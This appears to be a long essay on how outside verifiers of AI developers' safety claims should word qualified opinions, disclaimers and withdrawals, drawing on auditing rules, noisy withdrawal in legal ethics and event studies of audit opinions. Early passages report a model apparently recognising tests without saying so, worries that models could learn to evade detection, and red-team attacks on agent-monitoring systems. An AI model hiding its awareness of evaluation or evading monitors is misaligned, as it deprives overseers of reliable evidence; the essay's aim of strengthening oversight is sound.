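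Apollo Research seems to have met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. In the model's system card, the technical report published with it, Anthropic acknowledged that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*). The model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, which would have looked like progress to anyone who relied on its written reasoning.

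Under the auditors' rule, the verifier should issue a disclaimer here, because evidence is missing and the gap is pervasive, meaning it could affect any of the behaviour Apollo observed. An adverse opinion isn't justified, since a test that can't detect harmful goals provides no evidence that the model has them.

METR had the same worry about the same model a few weeks later, but it expressed this in a single "uncertain" grade and still agreed that the overall risk was very low. METR was judging the total risk, so it could point to the limits of the model's abilities and to its record in public use. Apollo was judging a claim about the model's goals, which depended on evidence from its own tests, and those tests couldn't provide it. The same weakness can therefore be pervasive for a claim about a model's goals but confined for a claim about the total risk.

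The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic treated Apollo's failure to get results as a minor procedural detail. Auditing rules make a disclaimer much harder to overlook. The auditor must use the heading "Disclaimer of Opinion" and write that the company *engaged* it to audit the accounts, instead of the usual statement that it *audited* them. AI verifiers should copy both rules, because "Apollo tested the model before release" would sound reassuring even if the tests had established nothing.

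Disclaimers may become more common as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become *more* worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle whether they had, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

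### Stating a reservation without revealing the secret

A verifier can usually say how a problem affects the claim without describing the problem itself. Readers need to know which part of the claim is affected, in which direction and by how much, and whether the verifier found an error or couldn't look for one.

Auditors have to provide most of this already. They state the size of an error where practicable and, if evidence is missing, explain why they couldn't get it. If a company omits required information, the auditor must describe the nature of the omission and, where practicable, supply the missing information unless law or regulation forbids it. The IAASB makes no exception for confidentiality agreements. An AI verifier will often have signed one, so its contract should give it the right to describe an omission in general terms.

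Suppose the verifier has counted 28 successes because Larkfield's software misses one way of completing the hazardous task. Describing that method would be dangerous, but the opinion doesn't need it:

> **Qualified opinion**
>
> Larkfield AI states that Larkfield-2 completed a hazardous proxy task in 20 of 400 runs (5%), below the company's 10% threshold. We rescored every run and counted 28 successes (7%). Larkfield's scoring software does not recognise one way of completing the task, which we cannot safely describe. In our opinion, except for this undercount of eight successes, the claim is correct in all material respects.

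The IAASB advises against replacing "except for" with "subject to" or "with the foregoing explanation", because those phrases are not clear or forceful enough.

If Larkfield withholds 150 logs for security reasons, the verifier might write:

> **Disclaimer of opinion**
>
> Larkfield AI engaged us to assess its claim that Larkfield-2 completed a hazardous proxy task in 20 of 400 runs, below its threshold of 10%. We do not express an opinion on this claim. Larkfield chose 250 logs for us to read and withheld the other 150, citing security. Its board refused our request to release them. We counted 12 successes in the 250 logs we read. The claim would be false if 28 or more of the other 150 runs succeeded, and we had no other way to check them.

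This version leaves out everything that went well, such as how helpful Larkfield's staff were or how carefully they kept the logs. Similarly, auditors who disclaim generally can't add a section on other important parts of the audit, because it might make the accounts look more credible than they should. They still have to report any other problem that would have led to a reservation, so they can't use a disclaimer to avoid mentioning a known error.

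Although carefully worded, the qualified opinion reveals that there is more than one way to complete the task, which might help someone who had tried only one. A specialist in the hazard should read the text before publication. If that detail is too dangerous to publish, the verifier can shorten the explanation to "a scoring error" and keep the corrected count, which readers need more than the explanation.

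The verifier should show the developer the wording of its opinion before publishing it. Auditors do this with the board, to confirm the facts and to let the company provide further information. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have a similar chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. Larkfield could fairly object that the count should be 27, but it shouldn't be able to have "qualified" removed from the heading.

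### Whether any AI review has been adverse

No published review of a major AI developer's safety claims seems to have amounted to an adverse opinion. METR did not use the grade "critical issue" in either of its two reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6, and it also agreed in its 2025 review of an earlier report that the risk was low. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology in its October 2026 review but affirmed that the risk was low.

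The May 2026 review came closest to an adverse opinion. METR wrote of Anthropic's section on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. METR was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's argument was sufficient, but agreed with the conclusion because of the outside evidence. Its opinion was close to clean on the claim "the risk is very low", but would have been adverse on the claim "this report shows that the risk is very low". A verifier should make clear which of these claims it is judging, because a company can quote the agreement and leave out the criticism.

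Verifiers have published unfavourable findings other than adverse opinions. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. But a list of weaknesses is an adverse opinion only if the company had claimed that its monitoring didn't have them.

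The lack of adverse opinions may mean that the developers' main conclusions have been right so far, perhaps because current models aren't capable enough to make "the risk is low" false. There are less comforting explanations too. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, although it let METR publish without redactions. Developers also see criticism early enough to correct or withdraw a false claim. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25, more than six weeks before publication. This makes the final report more accurate, but readers may never see the claims that would have failed.

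A clearer test may come from Anthropic's own thresholds. After METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration." This was her personal reading, not METR's formal opinion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had promised, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would soon report where it stood against that policy. If Anthropic claims to be below the threshold and METR concludes otherwise, METR will have grounds for an adverse opinion.

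## What a verifier can do when it cannot sign

Sometimes choosing a different opinion won't solve a verifier's problem. The developer may refuse to correct a claim the verifier knows is false, or the verifier may learn that an opinion it has already signed is wrong.

Suppose Ostrey Assurance, which signed the opinion on Larkfield's 400 runs, discovers in November 2026 that Larkfield had supplied a weakened copy of the model. The logs were genuine and the repeated runs matched them, but both came from the wrong model. Larkfield admits this privately but refuses to correct its claim. An insurer is still using the opinion to set Larkfield's premiums. Ostrey promised readers it would announce any lapse, but its contract doesn't give it the right to do so and makes everything it learned confidential.

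Ostrey's options, from the weakest to the most forceful, are:

| Step | What outsiders learn | What a strict confidentiality agreement allows |
|---|---|---|
| Press for changes | Nothing, unless the developer corrects its claim | Yes, since the developer already knows the facts |
| Issue a disclaimer | That the verifier could not reach a conclusion | Only if the developer approves the text |
| Resign silently | Nothing, unless they knew about the engagement | Yes, if the contract lets the verifier leave |
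| Resign with a stated reason | That the verifier left, and roughly why | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Withdraw an earlier opinion | That they should stop relying on it | Often unclear |
| Tell a regulator | Possibly nothing, but the regulator gets the evidence | Only if the contract or the law permits it |

Private pressure often works. METR's comments repeatedly led Anthropic to revise its reports. But a developer has less reason to listen if it knows that the verifier can only apply pressure privately.

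Of the public steps, withdrawing the opinion would help the insurer most, and Ostrey could do it without mentioning the weakened model. If Ostrey resigned silently, the insurer would go on using the opinion. A disclaimer doesn't fit this case, because Ostrey has evidence that the claim is false.

A verifier doesn't have to take the steps in this order. If a model could cause serious harm within days, the verifier should go straight to a regulator.

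### Noisy withdrawal in legal ethics

Lawyers face a similar conflict because they owe confidentiality to clients whose false statements they may have helped to support. The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) addressed this conflict in Formal Opinion 92-366 (1992). *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud* (Daly, 2000) describes a case adapted from that opinion. A lawyer writes to a bank, in connection with a loan, that her client's customer contracts are legally enforceable. She later learns that some of the contracts had been fraudulently altered before she read them. The client admits this but refuses to tell the bank.

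The committee concluded that, in some circumstances, the lawyer could stop acting for the client and disavow her letter, which is called a *noisy withdrawal*. She doesn't tell the bank about the altered contracts, but the bank will probably guess that something is wrong.

According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Noisy Withdrawals Urban Bankruptcy Legend or Invaluable Ethical Tool*, the committee permitted lawyers to disavow their work but did not require it. They could do so only if the client was using the work in a continuing fraud or intended to use it in a future one, not if the fraud was over. A strong dissent would have forbidden the lawyer to disavow her work even in the case before the committee.

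New York's own rule let a lawyer withdraw an opinion that someone still relied on if it rested on materially inaccurate information or if someone was using it to further a crime or fraud. Daly points out that the rule was hard to apply. The lawyer had to know that the bank was still relying on her letter, but asking could alert the bank. If she acted on a mistaken suspicion, her client could sue her. Daly found no reported court decisions applying the rule and few anecdotes about lawyers using it. She suggests that these difficulties may explain why, but also that lawyers may have used the threat of withdrawal to make clients stop.

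An AI verifier can tell more easily than a lawyer whether anyone still relies on its opinion, because it publishes the opinion and can assume that somebody relies on it until the date it lapses. The ABA's ban on disavowing work after a fraud has ended also makes less sense for a verifier, since outsiders use old opinions to judge whether a developer has been honest.

A noisy withdrawal works best when the person who hears it can investigate. In a US bankruptcy, the debtor's lawyer needs the court's approval to leave. If the client won't correct a fraud, the American Bankruptcy Institute article advises the lawyer to ask quickly for permission to leave, cite the ethics rules that make it impossible to continue, and disavow any false filings if necessary. The judge can then appoint a trustee, who can waive the client's right to secrecy and question the lawyer. The article also describes a case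 where a hint would be too weak. The company's president calls from an airport with $1 million of the company's cash and a one-way ticket, and the lawyer has to disclose the fraud immediately and directly.

More recent guidance also favours telling a judge in confidence over telling the public. According to the New Hampshire Bar Association's summary of the ABA's Formal Opinion 519 (December 2025), lawyers who ask to withdraw from a case should disclose only what is reasonably necessary and, where possible, do so privately to the judge or under seal.

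### The SEC's proposal to make it compulsory

After the collapse of Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make companies' lawyers report evidence of serious violations to senior management and, if that failed, to the board. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) also proposed rules on what lawyers should do if the board did not respond properly either.

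The proposed duty applied if a lawyer reasonably believed that a material violation was continuing or about to happen, and that it was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. An outside lawyer would have to:

- resign, citing only "professional considerations";
- tell the SEC about the resignation within one business day;
- promptly disavow any part of a filing that the lawyer had helped prepare and believed might be materially false.

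A lawyer employed by the company could keep the job but would have to disavow the filings. If the violation was over, both kinds of lawyer could act but would not have to. The company's chief legal officer would have to tell any replacement why the previous lawyer had left, so that the company couldn't hire someone who knew nothing about the problem.

The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) summarises the views of commenters, more of whom opposed the idea than supported it. Some argued that the SEC had no authority to require it, as did the D.C. Bar's Corporation, Finance and Securities Law Section. Others argued that it would conflict with state ethics rules, or that foreign lawyers would break their own countries' laws by complying. The ABA warned that it would drive "a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". Several commenters predicted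 that companies would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might learn something they would have to act on. Supporters replied that the duty to report to the board would achieve little if the board could ignore the report.

The SEC then offered an alternative. The lawyer would resign and notify only the company, which would have to announce this publicly within two business days. If the company failed to tell the SEC, the lawyer could do so. This placed the duty to disclose on the company and avoided some conflicts over confidentiality. The company would also inform investors directly, whereas under the first version the lawyer would have notified only the SEC. But the alternative required stronger evidence of a violation, did not cover past violations, and dropped the duty to disavow false filings.

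Simon (2003), in *Proposed SEC Standards*, notes that the final rules included the duty to report within the company but left out noisy withdrawal. The SEC extended the comment period and never adopted either version. Halper, Mills and colleagues (2022), in *SEC Commissioner Signals Need To Fulfill Mandate Of Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, report that SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee was still calling Section 307 an "unfulfilled mandate" in March 2022.

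The objection about loyalty is much weaker for an AI verifier than for a lawyer. A company needs to speak freely to the lawyer who defends it, but it hires a verifier so that other people can trust its claims. The prediction about meetings is more worrying. Frontier developers mostly choose how much access to give, so one that fears a noisy exit may show the verifier less or hire someone more accommodating. It would help if all verifiers used the same exit terms, because a developer could not avoid them by changing verifiers.

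### How auditors' departures become public

When a financial auditor leaves a listed company in the United States, the company must report the departure on Form 8-K, a public notice of important events, normally within four business days. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements over accounting or auditing. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly, so the auditor can openly contradict the company.

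Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act adds a route to the regulator. It applies when an auditor concludes that an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and that this is likely to lead to a modified opinion or a resignation. The auditor reports this to the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC and show the auditor that it has done so. If the board misses the deadline, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in that report.

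In the UK, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor who leaves a listed company to send the company a statement of the reasons and any connected circumstances that shareholders or creditors should know about. The company must circulate the statement or ask a court for permission not to, on the ground that the auditor is seeking needless publicity for something defamatory. The auditor also files the statement on the public register unless the court grants the company's request.

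In all three arrangements, the law overrides the client's wish for secrecy. The American notice and the British statement also tell the public when an auditor leaves before signing anything. Noisy withdrawal doesn't cover that case, because the auditor has no opinion to withdraw.

### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a maker of servers for AI data centres, shows how much outsiders can learn from such a notice. In July 2024, during its first audit of the company, Ernst & Young (EY) raised concerns about transparency and internal controls, and the board set up a special committee to investigate. ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that information from this review led EY to question the company's commitment to integrity and the board's independence from the chief executive.

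EY resigned in October without completing the audit. In a letter quoted by Capital Brief, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on the representations of management and the audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management".

EY took most of this angry-sounding wording from the SEC's rule on auditor changes. The rule lists the auditor warnings that a company must disclose, including that the auditor cannot rely on management's representations or is unwilling to be associated with its accounts. EY added the reference to the audit committee, the directors who are supposed to oversee management on the shareholders' behalf. Specialists could recognise both the standard warning and the addition.

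The filing became public on October 30, and the shares fell $16.05 that day, about a third, to $33.07. Investors thought the resignation was important, but the fall doesn't measure how likely they thought fraud was, because the resignation also meant more delay for accounts that were already late. The company had also been in trouble before. Nasdaq delisted it in 2018 (Fortune, 2024), and in 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations.

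Outsiders could draw different conclusions as more became public:

| Date in 2024 | What became public | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| August 30 | The board had formed a committee to investigate | Someone had raised a serious concern, which might prove unfounded |
| October 30 | EY had resigned and no longer trusted management or the audit committee | The problem was serious enough for EY to give up the client, but the accounts could still be right |
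| November 5 | The committee had found no evidence of fraud so far | The committee and EY disagreed |
| November 18 | BDO, another large firm, had taken over as auditor | BDO thought an audit was possible, but had not yet confirmed any figures |
| December 2 | The committee's final findings cleared management and the board of misconduct | Fraud was less likely, but EY's reasons remained unclear |

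*Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* (Wollman and Ford, 2024) reports that lawyers from Cooley and forensic accountants from Secretariat Advisors worked on the review. The committee recommended new heads of finance and legal affairs. Super Micro's shares rose on the news.

Besides clearing management, the committee determined that the facts it had examined did not support EY's resignation or stated conclusions, according to the company's account as relayed by TipRanks. The committee had reported interim findings to EY on October 2, so EY knew at least some of the evidence in the company's favour when it resigned.

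The two sides could both be partly right, because the committee was looking for evidence of misconduct, while EY had to decide whether it could trust what people at the company told it. An auditor can lose that trust without being able to prove wrongdoing. The committee's recommendation to replace the finance chief is at least consistent with some of EY's concerns. In February 2025 Super Micro filed its delayed accounts, audited by BDO, and disclosed material weaknesses in its internal controls.

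There were reasons to doubt both sides. The board had appointed the committee that cleared it. EY gave up a client by leaving, which makes its warning more credible, but an auditor that fears lawsuits may leave too readily. Outsiders could not tell which side was right because EY never published the information that changed its mind.

For an AI verifier, the case shows that a short standard statement can be a strong signal and that a mistaken one could do a lot of harm. A verifier that can't publish its evidence should have a second senior person with access to that evidence approve the statement before it goes out.

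### Disagreement inside the verifier

A verifier's staff may also disagree about whether to sign the opinion. If the lead reviewer decides alone and the others are bound by the same confidentiality agreement, readers will never know that anyone objected.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long let employees file a *differing professional opinion* when they disagree with an established agency position on a matter such as safety. A small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest names for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher level. If the employee wants the file published, the agency can release it after removing sensitive information. The NRC prohibits retaliation against people who use the procedure.

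This gives a dissenter a hearing from people who, unlike outside critics, can see the confidential evidence. Its weakness is that the agency still settles the dispute and chooses what to publish.

An AI verifier with a staff of 20 might struggle to find three uninvolved colleagues. It could instead agree with the developer at the start on one or two outside experts who may see the full evidence if a dispute arises. The verifier should also publish any dissent that remains after the review. For example, it could write, "Three of our four reviewers agree with the claim, and the fourth thinks the test was too easy." This reveals nothing hazardous and is more informative than a single grade of "mostly agree", which could mean that everyone had small doubts or that one person had a large one.

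The ABA did something similar with Formal Opinion 92-366. Because the dissent was public, lawyers could see that noisy withdrawal was contested and that a court might not accept it.

### What AI agreements and laws provide

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 don't provide for an exit notice or mention announcing a resignation, withdrawing an opinion or approaching a regulator. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may cover some of this. But if the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's work are both confidential, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a departing evaluator to say nothing.

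One clause in the excerpts contains two useful exceptions. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is too late for an opinion on a model that may be obsolete within one year. The clause also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, although the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. An evaluator with a legal duty like the one in Section 10A could therefore report to a regulator without breaking the contract, but one that merely thought it should report could not rely on this exception.

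SecureBio comes closer to a right of withdrawal because it publishes corrections. It issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate. It also reserves the right to decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate, but it does not commit to announcing that it has declined an evaluation or left one partway through.

The newer terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI give both verifiers some protection against being silenced, but none clearly gives them the right to resign and publicly say why. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate these contracts individually and that outsiders rarely see them, so it is hard to know how common such rights are. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for legal protection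 for auditors who act in good faith.

California's SB 53 offers a partial route to a public authority, since it lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But a false claim about a test score would not normally count as such an incident. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, so they seem to exclude people who work for an outside verifier. Under the White House accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, but a verifier would need to go elsewhere if the board ignored a warning.

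### Clauses for an AI engagement

For now, the contract has to provide what the law does not. These clauses would cover most of what Ostrey lacked, but a lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

> Either party may announce this engagement, its subject and its start date. When it ends, the developer will announce within two business days whether the verifier finished, resigned or was dismissed. If the developer does not, or if its account is wrong, the verifier may publish its own. A verifier that leaves early may publish one or more of these statements: "We could not get the evidence we needed"; "We can no longer rely on what the developer tells us"; "The developer would not correct a claim that we believe is false"; "We left for reasons unrelated to the claim." If the verifier reasonably believes that a published opinion is materially wrong or rests on false evidence, it may announce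 that readers should no longer rely on it. It will first give the developer three business days to respond, unless delay could cause serious harm. Nothing in this agreement prevents the verifier or its staff from giving information in confidence to a public authority responsible for AI safety, and they need not tell the developer. The verifier may explain its departure in full to any verifier that the developer hires to replace it, under the same duty of confidentiality. These rights survive the end of the agreement and apply equally if the developer dismisses the verifier. The developer will not withhold fees or sue over statements made in good faith under these terms.

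The start notice matters because people can't tell that a verifier has left if they never knew it was there. Dismissal must be treated the same as resignation because a developer that expects a resignation could otherwise fire the verifier first.

The fixed reasons keep the negotiation short and let the developer's lawyers see in advance exactly what the public might read. But a verifier with an unusual problem may find that none of them fits. The last reason also creates a problem, because once verifiers can announce that they left for unrelated reasons, readers will be suspicious of any who don't, even those who just wanted to avoid publicity.

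A developer will probably resist the regulator clause most, because the regulator may not keep secrets well or may pass them to a rival government agency. The contract could name the regulator and require secure delivery. It should not require the verifier to get the developer's consent or give it advance notice, since either would give a dishonest developer time to destroy evidence.

The three days' notice before a withdrawal gives Larkfield time to show that Ostrey has made a mistake about the model before the announcement damages Larkfield's business. But if Ostrey is right, the insurer relies on a false opinion for three more days. That delay seems acceptable when the opinion is used to set an insurance premium, but not when a hospital or a power company is about to install the model.

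With these clauses in place, Ostrey could publish this:

> Ostrey Assurance has resigned from its engagement with Larkfield AI and withdrawn its opinion of 5 October 2026 on Larkfield-2. Readers should no longer rely on that opinion. Larkfield would not correct a claim that we believe is false.

The insurer would not learn about the weakened copy. But it could stop using the opinion at once and ask Larkfield to pay for a new test, with the insurer's own expert choosing the model from the ones customers use.

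## How investors and regulators have reacted to modified audit opinions

Ostrey's notice would tell the insurer to stop relying on the Larkfield opinion, but readers do not always act on an auditor's doubts. The best evidence on when they do comes from company audits, because investors who take a doubt seriously can sell their shares and researchers can measure how far the price falls.

Researchers use "modified opinion" more loosely than auditing standards do. Many study *going-concern warnings*, in which an auditor reports substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next 12 months. In the United States, the auditor adds this warning to an otherwise clean opinion, because a company's accounts can be accurate even if it is running out of money. Reactions to these warnings are therefore only indirect evidence of how readers treat qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers.

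### How an event study measures a reaction

An *event study* compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

> abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The return on the whole market often serves as the expected return. Suppose a listed retailer publishes a qualified opinion on a day when most shares fall slightly:

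| Day | Retailer's share | Market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +1.0% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Announcement | −4.0% | −1.0% | −3.0% |
| Day after | −1.0% | +0.5% | −1.5% |

Adding the three daily figures gives a *cumulative* abnormal return of −4%. Researchers can instead compound the daily returns, as an investor who held the share would experience them. The two methods give nearly the same answer over three days but can differ considerably over a year.

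A single company's share price can easily move 4% by chance, so researchers average the results for many companies. If the three-day figures have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 1.9 points for 10 companies and 0.6 points for 100. An average fall of 2% would be hard to distinguish from chance with 10 companies but clear with 100.

Other news can distort the measured effect of an opinion, even in a large sample. The retailer may announce a heavy loss on the same morning as its qualified opinion. The 4% fall would then reflect both, making the opinion look more influential than it is. Investors may also have heard about the trouble months earlier. If they have already sold, the price may barely move when the opinion appears, even if the auditor was right, and the opinion will look less influential than it is.

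Researchers can compare the retailer with a similar company that received a clean opinion, or adjust for the size of its loss. They can also look for companies that published their loss and their audit opinion on different days. The choice of method probably explains much of the disagreement between studies.

### Reactions to qualified opinions

Early studies of how prices react to modified audit opinions had mixed results. According to *Market Reaction to Modified Audit Opinions*, a review of the research, Chow and Rice (1982) and Dodd and colleagues (1984) found no significant reaction, while Loudder and colleagues (1992) found a negative one.

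One possible reason is that researchers had the wrong dates. An opinion could reach American investors through several channels, so it was hard to tell when they first learned of it. But the working paper *When auditors say “no”, does the market listen?*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, notes that later studies with more precise dates found effects that were either very small or limited to opinions the press had reported.

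In 1986 Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich found that share prices fell when the Wall Street Journal reported a "subject to" opinion, a qualification that American auditors then used for unresolved uncertainties. The finding was puzzling because the opinions were already public, and it is doubtful. Letourneau repeated the test with more recent data in *Evidence on whether media disclosure of "subject to" audit opinions affects stock prices* and concluded that the reaction did not exist.

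Investors may already have known about the problems behind qualified opinions. Shevlin and Whittred (1984), in *Audit Qualifications and Share Prices*, found no substantive evidence that prices moved in the month when companies announced qualified opinions. But companies with certain types of qualification had done badly in the previous twelve months, so their auditors may have been right without telling investors anything new.

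China offers a better test, because its regulator lets companies publish accounts that their auditors believe break accounting or disclosure rules. For example, Yanzhong's auditor qualified its opinion on the company's 1995 accounts because Yanzhong had counted investment gains and interest as operating income and refused to reclassify them. The dispute was about how to classify income, but the audit firm received many calls asking whether Yanzhong was close to bankruptcy.

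Chen, Su and Zhao (2000), in *An Emerging Market's Reaction to Initial Modified Audit Opinions*, found that modified opinions were associated with significantly lower share returns on the Shanghai exchange. Across 96 announcements from 1996 to 1998, companies lost an average of 2% of their value in the three days around the announcement. Some of that reaction may have been mistaken, because modified opinions were new in China and other investors may have misread them the way Yanzhong's callers did.

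Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) examined a much larger sample (2,383 Chinese companies from 1995 to 2011 in the working paper). About 7% of the annual reports had reservations about accounting or disclosure, about 3.5% had going-concern warnings, and some had both. From ten trading days before each annual report to two days after it, companies with clean opinions beat the market by 0.25%, while those with accounting or disclosure reservations trailed it by 1.98% and those with going-concern warnings by 3.21%.

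The annual reports also contained bad financial news. To separate its effect from that of the audit opinions, the researchers built a score from eight measures, including profit, cash flow and debt. After they adjusted for this score, going-concern warnings had a statistically significant effect, but accounting and disclosure reservations no longer did.

In a further test, the researchers allowed for the possibility that investors treat the same financial score differently depending on the opinion. Neither kind of opinion then had a significant separate effect, but investors punished weak finances more heavily if the auditor had modified the opinion. The auditor's doubt seems to have changed how investors interpreted the other figures. They were right to react more harshly, because companies with modified opinions recovered more slowly than companies with nearly identical scores and clean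 opinions.

Prices began to fall seven or eight trading days before the reports came out, although Chinese law treats the type of opinion as inside information. The researchers suggest that this could happen without leaks, because companies with modified opinions usually publish late and investors can guess that a delayed report contains one.

*The value of audit qualifications in China* (Czernkowski, Green and Wang, 2010), however, found no evidence that modified opinions had significant value to investors. It studied Shanghai companies after several regulatory changes meant to strengthen confidence in audits. Overall, the evidence supports a modest investor reaction to qualified opinions in China, though the accounts alone might have caused much of it.

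### Going-concern warnings and the news around them

The American evidence on going-concern warnings is more extensive. In *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, Menon and Williams (2010) used a much larger sample than earlier researchers and found that shares fell by more than expected when companies disclosed a warning. Shares fell further if the auditor cited trouble obtaining finance. This is plausible because a company that can't borrow may fail within weeks, while one with falling sales may last for years.

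The reaction was also stronger at companies where institutions such as pension and investment funds held more of the shares. These institutions have the staff to read an auditor's report closely, and some can question the company's managers in private.

Companies that receive warnings are already in trouble, however, so their shares might have fallen anyway. *Does Institutional Investor Behavior Influence the Market Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports?* (Kaplan, Mowchan and Weisbrod, 2014) matched companies that had received a first warning with similarly distressed companies that had not. The warned companies still had worse returns when they filed their annual reports, especially if institutions had been selling their shares during the year.

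Myers, Shipman and colleagues argue in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (2018) that such matching doesn't work. When they matched companies on profitability, debt and measures of distress, about 9% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with about 0.5% of the companies they were matched with. The warned companies evidently had much more serious problems that the matching had missed, such as a broken loan agreement or a dispute with a regulator.

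They therefore compared companies that had all received warnings but had published them at different times. Most companies released the warning together with their earnings, and their shares fell sharply. Others announced their earnings first, and the researchers found no significant reaction when these companies later published the warning. They concluded that the warning itself adds much less than earlier studies had suggested, and that investors seem to anticipate bankruptcy mainly from what managers disclose with the earnings.

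This comparison would be weaker if companies that choose to announce early differed from the rest, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how surprising their earnings were or how often they later went bankrupt. Their method seems more convincing than matching, at least for measuring the effect of the warning on the day it appears.

The auditor's total influence could still be larger. Under American rules, managers must prominently disclose in the accounts the financial difficulties that led to a warning. If managers describe a problem candidly because they know the auditor will raise it, an event study attributes the fall in price to their disclosure. Similarly, when METR persuades Anthropic to revise a safety report, readers may learn more from the revision than from METR's review.

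In *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors*, Geiger and Kumas (2018) examined records of trades by American institutions. The institutions were unusually heavy net sellers from about six months before a company's first going-concern warning until about three months after it. They seem to have expected the warning, or at least noticed the trouble that led to it.

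Even these investors appear to have learned something from the auditor's stated reasons. Institutions sold more when the auditor gave more severe reasons for the warning, but only after publication. Before then, they could apparently tell that a company was in trouble but not how serious the auditor's reasons would be. This is some of the better evidence that reasons are worth including in an opinion even when experts already expect the verdict.

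### What happens to prices over the following year

If investors understand a warning, the share price should adjust quickly, and the share should then perform about as well as others with similar risks. A continued fall would suggest that investors had underreacted.

*In denial?* (Taffler, Lu and Kausar, 2004) found that British companies did 24% to 31% worse than comparable investments in the year after a going-concern warning. *The Going‐Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) found a 14% fall over the following year for American companies that received first warnings between 1993 and 2005. When auditors later withdrew a warning, prices adjusted fully at once, so investors seemed to accept good news from auditors more readily than bad news.

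Over a year, though, the result depends heavily on the expected return that researchers subtract. Small companies and companies with low share prices relative to their assets tend to earn different returns from the rest of the market. A *factor model* allows for this. In one version, researchers put the companies that received a warning in the past year into a portfolio and estimate:

> portfolio return − safe return = α + β × (market return − safe return) + s × (small-company effect) + h × (low-price effect) + error

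Here β, s and h measure how strongly the portfolio moves with the market and with those two types of company. The remaining average return, α, is the abnormal return. Some researchers add a term for *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have recently fallen to keep falling for a while. This matters because most companies with warnings have already had a bad year.

In *Does the stock market underreact to going concern opinions?*, Ogneva and Subramanyam (2007) found no significant negative abnormal returns in Australia. In the United States, the apparent fall disappeared when they used factor models or adjusted for momentum. Kausar and his co-authors attributed the disagreement to technical choices, such as how to find the warnings, treat extreme results and assign a return to a company whose shares stop trading.

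In the Chinese data, Chen, Hu and colleagues found no reliable fall in the following year. In the model above, the yearly abnormal return was −1.02% after accounting and disclosure reservations and +0.86% after going-concern warnings, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Assigning a total loss to every company that left the exchange made little difference, but the portfolios included only 11 such companies.

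If investors tended to ignore auditors, it should have been easy to see in China, where individuals do most of the trading and could rarely bet against a share during those years. The case for a general underreaction looks weak, although British investors may have been slow. Kausar and colleagues did find a fall, but trading costs left little profit from exploiting it, which may be why the prices stayed wrong for so long.

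### Whether warnings predict defaults better than public data

Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may believe an auditor who is wrong. A better test of an auditor's opinion is whether it helps predict what happens to the company, after controlling for everything outsiders can see.

Auditors do predict failure to some extent. Chen, Hu and colleagues cite figures for American companies from 2000 to 2010. About 0.45% filed for bankruptcy, and 60.1% of these had received a warning a year earlier. So had 15.7% of the companies that did not file. For every 100,000 companies, those rates imply:

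| | Filed for bankruptcy | Did not file |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor gave a warning | 269 | 15,630 |
| Auditor gave no warning | 179 | 83,922 |

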